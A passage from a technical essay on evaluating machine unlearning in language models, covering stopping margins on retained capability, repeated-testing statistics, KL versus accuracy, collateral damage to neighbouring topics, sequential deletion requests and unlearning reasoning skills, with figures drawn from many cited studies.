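They also suggest shortening the test by dropping questions on which the original model's result doesn't vary. They ran the model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with some randomness in its answers, and the result was the same every time on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. Dropping these nearly halves the test and keeps most of the flips that compression causes. Dropping them is riskier for unlearning, which can remove a fact that the model used to get right every time. It also makes the same damage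 look larger in percentage points, so the developer would have to rescale the margin.

### Checking twenty times

If a run has 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one stops the run by mistake is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Successive checkpoints have similar weights and are tested on the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the real chance is between 5% and 64%.

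A bare threshold can do much worse. Suppose an undamaged model is tested on 500 questions with a one-point margin, and 10% of its answers flip between right and wrong. Noise alone pushes the measured drop past one point in about 24% of checks, so a run with many checks will probably halt even though the model is undamaged. With 14,000 questions, the chance is below one in ten thousand per check.

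Noise also lets some damaged models pass. With the same 500 questions, a model that is truly two points worse passes a check with a one-point margin about a quarter of the time. The next check would probably detect the damage, but the loop would then return the earlier checkpoint, which had passed by luck.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for repeated checks, divides the 5% significance level among them, so each of 20 checks has to reach the 0.25% level. This makes the test less sensitive. With 500 questions, the smallest significant drop rises from 2.3 to about 4.0 points. The Holm procedure loses less sensitivity, and *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, uses it for groups of paired comparisons. But Holm ranks all the results before determining which are significant, so it suits a review of saved checkpoints better than a decision to stop during the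 run. A developer can also use a small test as an alarm, then rescore the last few checkpoints on a larger set of fresh questions before choosing one.

### "No significant drop" and "a drop below the margin"

A test can fail to find a drop because there isn't one or because the test is too small. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) leaves out significance results for its smaller benchmarks for this reason. To show that a drop is inside the margin, a developer needs an upper limit on the drop, and this limit has to be below the margin. A one-sided 95% limit is

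$$\text{measured drop}+1.645\times\text{standard error}.$$

Suppose the margin is two points, the measured drop is one point, and 10% of the answers flip. With 500 questions, the drop isn't significant, but its upper limit is 3.3 points, so the model may well be outside the margin. With 14,000 questions, the drop is clearly significant, but its upper limit is 1.4 points, so the model is within the margin and the developer can safely accept it.

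If 10% of answers flip, this standard requires about 6,200 questions to give an undamaged model an 80% chance of passing with a one-point margin. A half-point margin requires about 25,000 questions, and a 0.1-point margin requires about 620,000. Detecting disruption as small as 0.1% therefore requires a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

### Accuracy, loss and KL as signals

As the GPT-Neo example showed, accuracy can miss serious damage. Suppose the original model assigns a probability of 70% to the correct option and 10% to each of three wrong options, and unlearning changes these to 40% and 20%. The model still gets the question right, so accuracy doesn't change. But the loss on the correct answer rises by 0.56 nats, and the KL divergence is 0.18 nats, 18 times the limit that Sondej and colleagues set on ordinary text.

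Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, count an unlearned model as materially damaged if its MMLU score falls by more than two points, or if its answers win less than 45% of comparisons with the original model's, where 50% would be a tie. On TOFU, a method called JensUn lowered MMLU only from 66.6% to 65.3%, but the model won just 11% of the comparisons, and its score for avoiding repetition fell from 546 to 236. When they made a smaller model forget ten public figures, none of the eight methods lowered MMLU by more than two points, but five had win rates below 45%. These are single runs, so a win rate of 43% may be only weak evidence of damage, but 11% is strong evidence.

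Loss and KL both detect changes that don't alter the model's top answer. The mathematics also suggests why Sondej and colleagues found KL steadier than loss.

In the earlier case, unlearning shifts the probabilities of two equally likely next tokens to 57% and 43%. The loss falls by 0.13 nats when the first token comes next and rises by 0.15 when the second does. If the two are equally common, estimating the average rise to within 0.001 nats takes about 20,000 such tokens. KL averages over both tokens at each position, so a single position is enough. Real text adds variation between positions, which affects both measures.

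The two also start differently. For a small weight change of size $t$ in a fixed direction,

$$\text{change in loss}\approx g\,t,\qquad \text{KL}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}F\,t^2,$$

where $g$ can have either sign and $F$ can't be negative. KL starts at its minimum, zero, so it can only go up at first. The loss may go down, for instance because the retain data resemble the test text. A loss margin then has extra room, and early improvement can offset later damage.

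KL can also miss lost capabilities, because it only covers the text the developer measures it on. Staying within a KL budget on Wikipedia passages may be weak evidence that the model can still write code.

### What a looser budget buys

Sondej and colleagues show how much the choice of margin matters. They repeated their biosecurity experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with KL budgets from 0.003 to 0.3. Each method used its best settings from the search at a budget of 0.01 and ran for up to 100 epochs so that it would reach every budget. They then briefly retrained each unlearned model on related hazardous text and recorded the highest probability it gave to the correct answers on held-out questions.

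The original model scored 16.8% on this test. After unlearning with RepSelect, the paper's own method, it scored 7.7% at the tightest budget and 0.5% at the loosest. Every other method stayed above 11.0% at every budget. Allowing more damage therefore produced much more lasting forgetting, but only with RepSelect.

The original model scored 71.3% on MMLU. With RepSelect, the score stayed between 68.7% and 70.4% for budgets up to 0.03, then fell to 61.4% at 0.1 and 49.4% at 0.3. At the loosest budget, the model had lost almost half of its advantage over guessing, and some of the low answer probability may reflect that general damage. KL grows roughly with the square of a small weight change, so this hundredfold range of budgets corresponds to perhaps a tenfold range in the size of the weight change.

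On this evidence, a KL limit of 0.01 is cautious for RepSelect, and 0.03 would probably have been acceptable too. Neither is necessarily a good default, because the same KL on Wikipedia text can come with very different damage elsewhere. At a KL of 0.3, RepSelect lost 22 points on MMLU, while the other methods stayed between 68% and 72%. One possible reason is that RepSelect concentrates its changes in specialised directions, which exam questions may depend on more than Wikipedia passages do. Comparing the methods "at equal disruption" is reasonably fair up to a KL of 0.03, but not at 0.3, where only their KL is equal.

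Tight margins on MMLU and KL can also conflict. At KL budgets up to 0.03, MMLU falls by 0.9 to 2.6 points, so a one-point MMLU margin would reject at least one model that the KL budget accepts. In another experiment at a KL of 0.01, Sondej and colleagues give the same original model an MMLU score of 64.0% and find a fall of only 0.2 points. The two starting scores differ by seven points, presumably because of the test setup. That difference is much larger than any sensible margin, so a developer has to score the original model under exactly the same conditions as the checkpoints rather than take its score from a published table.

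A curve of forgetting against damage is more informative than the result at one margin. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, describe a cheap way to move along such a curve after training. They blend the original weights $\theta_0$ with the unlearned weights $\theta_u$:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_u.$$

Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 restores retained performance, usually at the cost of some forgetting. They bring every method to the same retained level and then compare how much of the forget set remains. In their example, gradient ascent had forgotten more and NPO had retained more, so neither was clearly better. After this adjustment, NPO was ahead. Blending can also bring a model just inside a margin when the saved checkpoints are too far apart.

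### One ruined subject

An average over many tasks can stay inside the margin while one task collapses. If one of MMLU's 57 subjects has 100 questions and falls from 65% to the 25% expected from guessing, the model loses 40 correct answers. That lowers the total score by 0.3 points, or by 0.7 points if every subject is weighted equally. A one-point margin would allow either drop. A significance test on the total would probably miss it too, because if 10% of the 14,000 answers flip between right and wrong, losses and gains typically differ by about 37 answers by chance. The drops in virology and computer security that Li and colleagues found are an example of damage to single subjects that an average can hide.

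A drop in one subject would show up if the developer scored each subject separately and applied a limit to the worst one. But this again involves repeated testing, and 57 tests at the 5% level give about three false alarms on an undamaged model. Kübler and colleagues address this with a "max drop" test, which divides each task's drop by its standard error, takes the largest result, and simulates coin tosses to see how often chance would produce one as large. For one compressed model that had lost only 0.11 points overall, the pooled test found no significant drop (p = 0.21), but the max-drop test did (p = 0.014). The researchers tested many models in several ways, so this result could be a false alarm.

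Single subjects also need wider margins. With 100 questions and 10% of answers changing between right and wrong, the standard error is 3.2 points, so the test will detect a collapse in a subject but may miss a five-point loss. Extra questions are most useful in the subjects nearest the forget set, where damage is most likely. The retained tasks should also include some free writing, because the JensUn model would have passed any number of multiple-choice subjects that behaved like MMLU.

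### Ten small drops

Deletion requests keep arriving for as long as a model is in use. Suppose a developer allows each request to lower the retained score by 5% and measures every drop from the current model. After ten requests, the score can be down to

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

of its original value. A model that started at 65% would be at 39%, and every request would have passed.

Experiments on repeated requests show similar erosion. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) applied 300 unlearning requests in sequence to Llama 3 8B. They scored retained knowledge against a fixed reference model trained only on the data to keep, with 1 meaning a match. Under NPO, the score was 0.28 after 60 requests and 0.09 after 300. Under plain gradient ascent, it had reached 0.00 by the sixtieth request. The NPO model still scored 58.4% on MMLU, against the reference model's 66.0%, so MMLU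 again showed much less damage.

Xu and colleagues attribute part of this to overlap between requests. Similar requests share ordinary words and phrases, and each update lowers the probability of those shared tokens again. Their method filters out the repeated material, uses a gentler algorithm for requests that affect the model strongly, and updates only a quarter of the layers each time. With this method, the retained score fell from 0.88 after 60 requests to 0.71 after 120, then stayed about level.

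An unlearning request can also make later ones more harmful. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used NPO with retain training to remove five groups of TOFU authors in sequence. The model had already partly forgotten the later groups before their turn came, so unlearning them at full strength went too far. For a similar amount of forgetting, each request did more damage than it would have done to the original model, and the gap grew over the sequence. A stop would cap the damage from each request, but later requests would reach the cap sooner.

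Accuracy on retained questions can fall or rise as unlearning requests accumulate, so a developer can't predict the total damage from the first few. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, tested an existing method called MMU on models that answer questions about images. One model's accuracy on retained questions fell from 67.6% after ten requests to 42.7% after a hundred, while the original model stayed near 88%. A second model's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 57.3%, though it remained below the original's.

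The remedy is to measure every drop from the model as it was before the first request. If $R_0$ is that model's score and $R_k$ is the score after request $k$, the rule becomes

$$R_0-R_k\le m\quad\text{for every }k.$$

With a fixed baseline, all the requests share one allowance. If the total allowed drop is 5% of the starting score, spreading it evenly over ten requests leaves about 0.5% for each. For a model that starts at 65%, that is 0.33 points, too little for a paired test on all of MMLU to detect reliably. The total of 3.25 points is easy to detect, so the fixed baseline makes the limit easier to test as well as limiting the total loss. It also stops an unluckily low score from becoming the baseline for the next request. If the developer trains the model on new material between requests, the old score no longer works as a baseline, and the developer has to carry forward how much of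 the allowance has already been used.

In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) use a fixed reference for forgetting. They aim to keep the forget loss for each earlier request within a tolerance of its value when that request ended. The limit applies in both directions because drift one way would bring the content back, and drift the other way would forget it further at the expense of other abilities. Their method removes from each new update the parts that would affect how the network processes earlier forget sets. On TOFU and a benchmark of real people, unlearning methods preserved more general ability with this step than without it. But the protection is approximate, and Belieni and colleagues note that small drifts can still add up. Their constraints also don't directly limit the drop in the retained score, so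 a developer would still need the early-stopping rule.

Once the shared allowance runs out, the developer can't process another request by editing the current weights. They can return to the original model and unlearn all the requests together, or train a separate small set of weight changes for each request, always starting from the original. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use the second approach and merge the changes. On the model where MMU fell to 42.7%, their method kept 75.6% after a hundred requests, down from 91.6% after ten, so the merged changes still seem to interfere with each other.

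Li, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *MLUBench*, avoid merging in most cases. A separate model identifies what each question is about and switches on the matching set of changes. Questions that match no set go to the original model. This prevents damage to retained abilities from building up in the weights, although the routing model can still misdirect a question. The original weights also still hold everything the model was supposed to forget.

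## Does staying inside the margin show that the forgetting was targeted?

A run that ends inside its margin may still have removed more than it should have. The argument that the forgetting was targeted is that general damage would also have lowered performance on the retained tasks, so if that performance held steady, the damage must have been specific to the forget set.

Staying inside the margin shows that the forgetting was targeted only if wider damage would have lowered scores on the retained tasks. Those tasks have to use the same general abilities as the forgotten task, be about as easy to damage, and be close enough to it in subject that nearby damage would affect them. Training on similar retain data also must not have kept their scores from falling.

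In an invented example, a developer removes a set of biology facts, with a one-point margin on MMLU. They run two biology tests of the same format and difficulty, one on the targeted facts and one on untargeted facts. Each question has four options.

| Test | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target biology facts | 62 | 32 | 30 |
| Matched biology facts, not targeted | 61 | 44 | 17 |
| MMLU | 64.0 | 63.2 | 0.8 |

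The run stays within the margin, with a 0.8-point drop in retained capability and a 30-point drop in accuracy on the target facts. But accuracy on untargeted biology (the middle row) also fell, by 17 points. If general damage lowered accuracy on the target facts by the same amount, only 13 of the 30 points are specific to them. The model lost 81% of its above-chance accuracy on the target facts and 47% on the other biology facts.

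The split is rough because the target score is close to the 25% expected from guessing and can't fall much further, so 13 points may understate the specific part. Even so, the model lost almost half of its measurable knowledge of neighbouring biology, while its MMLU score barely changed.

### Would general damage lower the retained tasks?

General damage can lower the score on one test and not another because the model favors some correct answers more strongly than others. Suppose the correct option leads the best wrong one by 3 logits on a typical MMLU question and by 0.5 on a question about an obscure protein. Damage that shrinks every lead by 1 logit leaves the MMLU answer right but makes the protein answer wrong. The scores then look like targeted forgetting, even though the damage isn't specific to proteins. Hazardous facts are often obscure, so a retained test full of easy questions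 is a poor comparison for them.

The retained tasks also have to test the ability that was damaged. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Zephyr-7B after RMU had been used to remove biosecurity knowledge, in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. Its MMLU score was 57.4%, down from 58.5%. They then wrote open questions around keywords from the forgotten papers and discarded any that the papers could help answer. A second language model graded the replies from 1 to 10.

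The average grade fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and 45.7% of the replies got the lowest grade, which usually meant they were incomplete or gibberish. The model couldn't even coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and molecular biology.

In another set, 98.7% of prompts got the lowest grade, but Ko and colleagues built that set by training a model to search for failures and keeping the worst ones, so the figure is mostly evidence that the search worked. The 45.7% is a better guide to what an ordinary user would see, although it comes from only 105 questions. These questions differ from MMLU in both subject and format, so we can't tell how much each difference explains why MMLU missed the damage.

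### Damage gathers near the target

Facts that look alike produce similar weight updates. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) gives an example in which unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearns "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly.

The 84% compares weight updates, and isn't a loss of accuracy. Let $g_P$ be the gradient of the loss on the Paris fact and $g_M$ the gradient on the Madrid fact. A small ascent step of size $\eta$ along $g_P$ raises the two losses by about

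$$\Delta_P\approx\eta\,\|g_P\|^2,\qquad \Delta_M\approx\eta\,g_P\cdot g_M,$$

so that

$$\frac{\Delta_M}{\Delta_P}\approx\cos(g_P,g_M)\,\frac{\|g_M\|}{\|g_P\|}.$$

Sondej and Yang measured the cosine between the two gradients. This equals the ratio of the two losses only if the gradients have the same length and the step is small. It doesn't measure how many questions about Madrid the model would get wrong after a full run.

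The overlap was around 8% for unrelated facts about chemistry or composers. For the Paris fact itself, it was 54% in German and only 4% in Portuguese. The update therefore overlapped more with a different fact in the same English wording than with the same fact in another language. It seems to have largely changed how the model completes sentences of the form "The capital of X is", and a broad exam has few questions like that.

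Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, derive a similar result for linear regression. Write $x_f$ for the features of one deleted example and $x_q$ for those of a retained one. After gradient ascent on the deleted example, the expected squared error on the retained one exceeds a retrained model's by approximately

$$c\,\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2,$$

where $c$ is the same for every retained example. If all the feature vectors have length 1, a retained example with a cosine of 0.9 to the deleted one suffers nine times as much damage as an example with a cosine of 0.3.

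They call the effect localized collateral forgetting, and they also measured it in image classifiers. They deleted half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, and compared each unlearned model with a retrained one. These are averages over five runs, in percentage points below the retrained model:

| Method | All retained pictures | Retained couches | Couches in the test set |
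|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.3 | 33.1 | 18.6 |
| Influence Unlearning | 0.3 | 25.0 | 17.6 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 0.5 | 2.2 | 6.6 |

Influence Unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted pictures. It has the highest overall retained accuracy of the three and would stay within a half-point margin. Its loss on couches barely changes the average because couches are only about 0.5% of the retained pictures, just as a single ruined subject barely changes an average MMLU score.

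Dolgova and Stich's method, Local Teacher Distillation, trains a small model on the retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones and uses its predictions as the new labels for the deleted pictures. It harmed performance on couches far less, so unlearning doesn't have to damage similar classes this much.

In *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) split the retain set into an adjacent part, closely related to the forget set, and a remote part. They trained a classifier to sort CIFAR-100 pictures into 20 broad groups, then made it forget aquarium fish, with four other kinds of fish as the adjacent set. An existing method, DELETE, lowered test accuracy from 85.3% to 82.1% on the remote classes and from 80.0% to 2.8% on the other fish. In another experiment, on photographs of faces, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the adjacent set from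 89.9% to zero, while accuracy on the remote set rose slightly.

Cheng and colleagues also have a method that first forgets the target, then repairs the adjacent set without undoing the forgetting. It kept accuracy on the other fish at 78.2%, but accuracy on the remote classes fell to 81.1%. A stopping rule with a four-point margin on the remote classes would therefore reject this model and accept the one that can no longer recognise fish.

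These collapses are partly a product of the set-up. Aquarium fish share a label with the other fish, so the easiest way for the model to get aquarium fish wrong is to stop answering "fish". Language models don't have such shared labels, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to them. Text classifiers do, and there the same problem can affect people. Cheng and colleagues trained a text classifier on data that wrongly marked toxic comments about LGBTQ people as normal, then tried to unlearn those examples. With a method called SalUn, accuracy on harmless comments about the same group fell from 95.5% to 57.6%, while accuracy on other comments fell from 85.6% to 81.1%.

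Text-generating language models show the pattern too. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that answers to retained questions changed more when the model represented those questions similarly to the forget set. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the effect across a range of distances. They started from the topics in the WMDP biosecurity questions, found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles nearest to each topic, and had a language model write about 353,000 questions from those articles.

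With all eight unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell more on topics near the target than on distant ones. Earlier tests of the same methods on MMLU had found only a minimal drop.

Even on the nearest Wikipedia topics, accuracy fell much less than it did on the original WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues think that the methods suppress particular wordings rather than the underlying concepts. If they are right, the same unlearning run can damage harmless neighbouring topics and leave much of the hazardous topic intact. But the generated questions may also be easier than WMDP's or different in style. The human study doesn't rule this out, because it compared generated questions with each other and not with WMDP's.

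### Harmless questions beside hazardous ones

An unlearned model can also fail a retained question because of the text around it. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA$^2$*, put a WMDP question in front of each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. A model unlearned with RMU scored 56.4% on ordinary MMLU and 29.4% with the hazardous question in front, barely above guessing. In one example, the model named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced gibberish when the same question followed a short preface about biosecurity.

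An extra question in the prompt might confuse any model, so unlearning may not explain the whole 27-point fall, but it probably explains a good part of it. Ling and colleagues' method moves the model's activations on hazardous text towards those on nearby harmless text, whereas RMU moves them towards a random direction. In a comparison at similar levels of forgetting, the model trained with their method scored 56.6% on ordinary MMLU and 43.0% with the hazardous question in front, a fall of 13.6 points.

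Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built the BLUR benchmark because they considered standard forget and retain sets too dissimilar. It puts a forget question and a harmless one in the same prompt. For example, a model that should have forgotten the Harry Potter books is asked what Harry sees in a magic mirror, then asked to name a kingdom from a different fantasy series. The score is the share of the original model's answer to the harmless question that reappears, in the same order, in the unlearned model's reply.

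After gradient ascent, this score was 0.31 when the harmless question came alone and 0.14 when it shared a prompt with another question. For a model that had unlearned facts about famous people, the scores were 0.25 and 0.09. Some of the drop may come from the combined format, because the original model would also have to divide its reply between two questions, and the main results don't include its score on combined prompts.

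Hu and colleagues ran a cleaner test on MMLU by replacing wrong options with terms from the hazardous papers and keeping the correct answers the same. Accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7% with RMU, but changed by less than a point with each of gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. The researchers suggest that these three methods had made the hazardous terms so improbable that the model could easily reject them as answers. The damage depends heavily on the method, so a developer who uses RMU has a particular reason to include such questions among the retained tasks.

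### Scores propped up by retain training

As DUCK showed on ImageNet, training on retain data can raise the retained score while the model gets worse. The same happens with language models. Ko and colleagues applied three methods to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to remove harmful answers. The retain set was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. After unlearning, the TruthfulQA score rose from 56.0% to 57.5–60.7%, depending on the method, but 32% to 75% of the replies to harmless questions near the forget set got the lowest grade.

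They also tried adding failed prompts to the retain set and unlearning again from the start. Replies to those prompts improved, but they found failures almost as easily as before when they searched again.

*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much similar retain data helps a neighbouring test. Replacing general Wikipedia text with retain data about neighbouring subjects raised the neighbour score from 0.56 to 0.58 with one method and from 0.60 to 0.62 with another. These gains are small, but many margins are also only one or two points.

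Protecting neighbours is a good reason to train on retained examples near the forget set, but those examples are a poor check for damage. Dolgova and Stich study a simplified model that unlearns by training on random labels. They show that further training on the whole retain set brings the model back into line with a retrained one on the retained examples, but a gap remains on unseen examples that resemble the forget set. In this setting, testing on the retained training examples would miss the damage.

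But when Sondej and Yang ran gradient difference with ordinary web pages about biology as retain data, the training did not reliably protect performance on WikiText, and often did not protect it on unseen pages from the same collection as the retain data. WikiText was a useful retained task in this case because the training had not kept performance on it artificially high.

### When a fall is the right result

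A retained-capability stop can also halt a run over a drop that should have happened. *Position* argues for reserving the word "unlearning" for matching a model retrained without the forget set, and notes that this can require losing capability. If the forget set taught the original model a general skill, the retrained model would lack that skill, so the unlearned model must lose it too, "even if that counterfactual model is less capable on some tasks".

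The fall that the stopping rule measures has two parts. With $R_{\text{ret}}$ for the retrained model's score on the retained tasks,

$$R_0-R_k=(R_0-R_{\text{ret}})+(R_{\text{ret}}-R_k).$$

The first bracket is the forget set's contribution to the score, and the second is collateral damage. Suppose the original model scores 64.0 and a model retrained without the forget set would score 61.5. Perfect unlearning would lower the score by 2.5 points, so a one-point margin would reject it. A model at 63.5 would pass. It would still score two points higher than the retrained model, probably because some influence of the forget set remains.

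When the forget set is a few hundred records out of a huge training set, the first bracket is presumably close to zero and the objection hardly matters. It matters more when the forget set is a large share of what the model learned about a subject. In the biology example, some of the 17 points lost on untargeted facts could be legitimate if the deleted papers had also taught the model those facts. A matched control can't show how much of the loss is legitimate, but Dolgova and Stich could exclude legitimate losses because they had a retrained model and counted only the losses it did not share.

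Developers whose aim is safety can reasonably reply that they never wanted to match a retrained model. A retrained model might still know how to make a pathogen, because the information also appears in documents that nobody deleted. It might also lack useful immunology that the original model learned from the hazardous papers. A student who asks about immunology is worse off without that knowledge, whichever documents it came from. Cheng and colleagues explicitly take this position and try to reduce performance on the forget set as far as possible while preserving everything related to it.

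*Position* accepts that such aims are valuable, though it would call them suppression or editing. It also accepts that a retrained model may invent wrong answers, but argues that neither point changes what a deletion request requires.

For the stopping rule, the dispute is about which model to use as the baseline. A safety developer should measure the drop in capability from the original model, and stopping is then correct even if retraining would have caused the same loss. A developer carrying out a deletion request should measure the drop from a retrained model or the best available substitute. *Position* suggests a smaller retraining study, or the strongest checkpoint from before the data entered training.

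A developer could use a study like that to estimate the first bracket for each retained task and widen the margin by that amount. In the example, the limit would be 3.5 points instead of 1. It would make sense to widen the margin only for tasks on which the retrained model's score falls, because on other tasks a wider margin would permit more damage.

### Matched control tasks

The most direct way to strengthen the inference is to test material that resembles the target but should survive. If the target score falls from $T_0$ to $T_1$ and the control score from $C_0$ to $C_1$, the specific part of the loss is

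$$(T_0-T_1)-(C_0-C_1).$$

In the biology example this is 13 points, with a standard error of around three points if each test has 500 questions.

When the aim is to forget particular facts, a developer can collect twice as many as they need, assign half to the forget set at random, and use the rest as controls. Any difference between the two halves then comes from the targeting or from chance. This doesn't work for removing a whole topic, because the model should forget the controls too. The controls have to come from just outside the topic instead, and someone has to decide where the topic ends. Hu and colleagues give the example of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines, an ordinary medical question about a toxin that could also serve as a weapon.

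The retained questions need to cover similarity in sentence structure as well as subject. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka et al., 2025) distinguishes facts directly connected to the target, facts about comparable people or things, and questions with the same sentence structure. For example, a question about when Donald Trump was born has the same structure as a target question about when the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi was born. The paper cites earlier work in which performance fell most on questions with the same structure, which is consistent with the overlap between Paris and Madrid. Scoring each kind separately helps show whether the model lost knowledge of a subject or the ability to answer questions of a particular form.

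*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) controls for format in models that handle both images and text by taking patterns from the forgotten answers, such as step-by-step instructions, and asking for the same patterns on harmless topics. Ling and colleagues use an even closer match. They keep the question and answer fixed and change only the cue before the question, which is either harmless or close to the hazardous topic. With the cue close to the hazardous topic, RMU scored 50.0% and their own method scored 56.2%.

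Dolgova and Stich also describe a low-compute way to find which retained examples are most at risk. They group the examples by similarity to the forget set, take a single gradient-ascent step on a copy of the model, and measure which groups lose the most accuracy. They use this to choose training data for their small model, but a developer could choose retained tasks the same way. A single step may miss damage that appears only later in a run, so the chosen tasks should supplement a broad test.

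### Unlearning a random set

A developer can also run a placebo test. They unlearn a random forget set of the same size with the same method, and stop at the same drop in the retained score. Then they test the model on the facts from the original forget set, which this run did not target.

Suppose the placebo run lowers MMLU by 0.8 points and the score on the target facts from 62 to 54. About 8 of the 30 points lost on the target facts in the real run would then come with any unlearning that lowers MMLU this much, and the other 22 would depend on what was in the forget set. Several random sets are better than one because they show how much this split varies.

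The choice of random set determines what the placebo rules out. A placebo that uses random text from all subjects measures how much general damage affects the target facts. One that uses random biology text measures how much the target facts suffer when the method is applied to any part of the subject, which is closer to what the matched control measures. If the target facts lose 8 points under the first placebo and 17 under the second, about 9 points of the loss come from applying the method to biology in general.

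Comparing runs at equal damage is fairer than comparing them after an equal number of steps. But as with equal KL, two runs that each lower the MMLU score by 0.8 points may have damaged very different capabilities.

### Curves instead of endpoints

A single before-and-after comparison can hide when the targeted forgetting took place. Suppose the developer in the biology example had also saved a checkpoint halfway through:

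| Checkpoint | Target biology | Matched biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62 | 61 | 64.0 |
| Halfway | 36 | 58 | 63.8 |
| End | 32 | 44 | 63.2 |

By the halfway point, scores had fallen by 26 points on the target facts and 3 on the matched ones, so 23 points of the drop were specific to the target. The second half of the run removed only four more points of target knowledge, but 14 points of neighbouring biology. Allowing a one-point drop on MMLU selects the last checkpoint, while allowing a three-point drop on the matched test selects the halfway one, which is clearly better.

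Rinberg and colleagues add a second dimension by plotting the loss against distance from the target. For a target topic $c$, they average the fall in accuracy over all topics $c'$ at distance $x$:

$$\text{ripple}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c':\,d(c,c')=x}\big[\text{accuracy before}-\text{accuracy after}\big].$$

General damage raises this curve at every distance, while targeted forgetting raises it only at distances near zero. Gradient difference caused steep accuracy losses at every distance. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the topic, accuracy recovered smoothly as the topics became more distant. The curves for ELM and RMU hardly changed when the researchers switched to other base models, so a developer may learn something about a method's side effects by testing it on a smaller model first.

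Across the eight checkpoints plotted for each run, RMU's accuracy declined steadily, as the stopping rule assumes. ELM's accuracy dropped sharply at the start and then partly recovered, so a rule that stops the first time accuracy falls outside the margin could end an ELM run just before its accuracy improves.

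## What happens when the thing to be forgotten is a reasoning skill?

A fact such as an author's birthplace matters to only a few questions. But solving geometry problems takes many abilities, such as reading the question, setting up an equation and doing the arithmetic, and the model needs most of them for other problems too. An update that weakens these abilities lowers both the target score and the retained score, so the run can reach the allowed drop in retained score and stop while the model still has most of the skill.

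The same damage to a model's reasoning lowers its score more on tests with long solutions. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. It then solves about 82% of such problems. If unlearning lowers the figure to 95% per step, the model solves only 60%, a drop of 22 points. On questions that take a single step, its score falls by just three points, from 98% to 95%.

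### Unlearning part of mathematics

In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, on 2,048 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They then trained it further using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

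The skill to forget was counting and probability, geometry and number theory, represented by 150 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The retained tasks were 200 MATH problems from other categories and 256 unused GSM8K problems. These are the numbers of problems each version solved, with every unlearning run lasting 50 steps:

| Version | MATH to forget (of 150) | MATH to retain (of 200) | GSM8K (of 256) |
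|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34 | 58 | 124 |
| After fine-tuning | 43 | 79 | 191 |
| After RLVR (start of unlearning) | 45 | 77 | 188 |
| Gradient ascent, learning rate 0.000003 | 42 | 80 | 184 |
| Gradient ascent, 0.000005 | 22 | 56 | 172 |
| Gradient ascent, 0.000007 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| MAST (the paper's method), 0.000005 | 37 | 76 | 190 |
| MAST, 0.00001 | 28 | 71 | 182 |

At the middle learning rate, gradient ascent lowered the target score by 15.3 percentage points, retained MATH by 10.5 and GSM8K by 6.25. At the lower rate, the model lost only three target problems, and the higher rate ruined the model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that ascent on all the weights has "no clean operating point", meaning no strength that lowers the target score by at least five points with little damage elsewhere. NPO and SimNPO did no better at the middle rate, where each lowered retained MATH by 11.5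 points.

Stopping on a drop in retained capability would have achieved little useful unlearning here. If the score on retained MATH may drop by at most five points, the low-rate model passes but still solves 42 of its 45 target problems, and the middle-rate model fails. These results come from the ends of separate runs, though, and a checkpoint from partway through the middle-rate run might have been a better compromise.

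An early-stopping rule based only on MMLU would have missed the damage. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the middle-rate model scored 37.6%, compared with 38.1% before unlearning. The test compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, so the model never had to write a solution.

Zhou and colleagues also tried adding ordinary training on a retain set, but this protected the model mainly by preventing the forgetting. At a strength that preserved the other scores, the target score fell only from 45 problems to 44, while the retained MATH score fell from 77 to 74.

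The experiment is weaker evidence about RLVR than the paper's title suggests. The base model already solved 34 of the target problems, fine-tuning raised this to 43, and RLVR added two. Gradient ascent cut the score to 22, well below the base model's 34, so it removed mathematics the model could do before fine-tuning or RLVR. The 150 problems also seem to be both the forget set and the test set, so part of the drop may be the loss of those particular solutions rather than the skill.

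### Changing fewer weights

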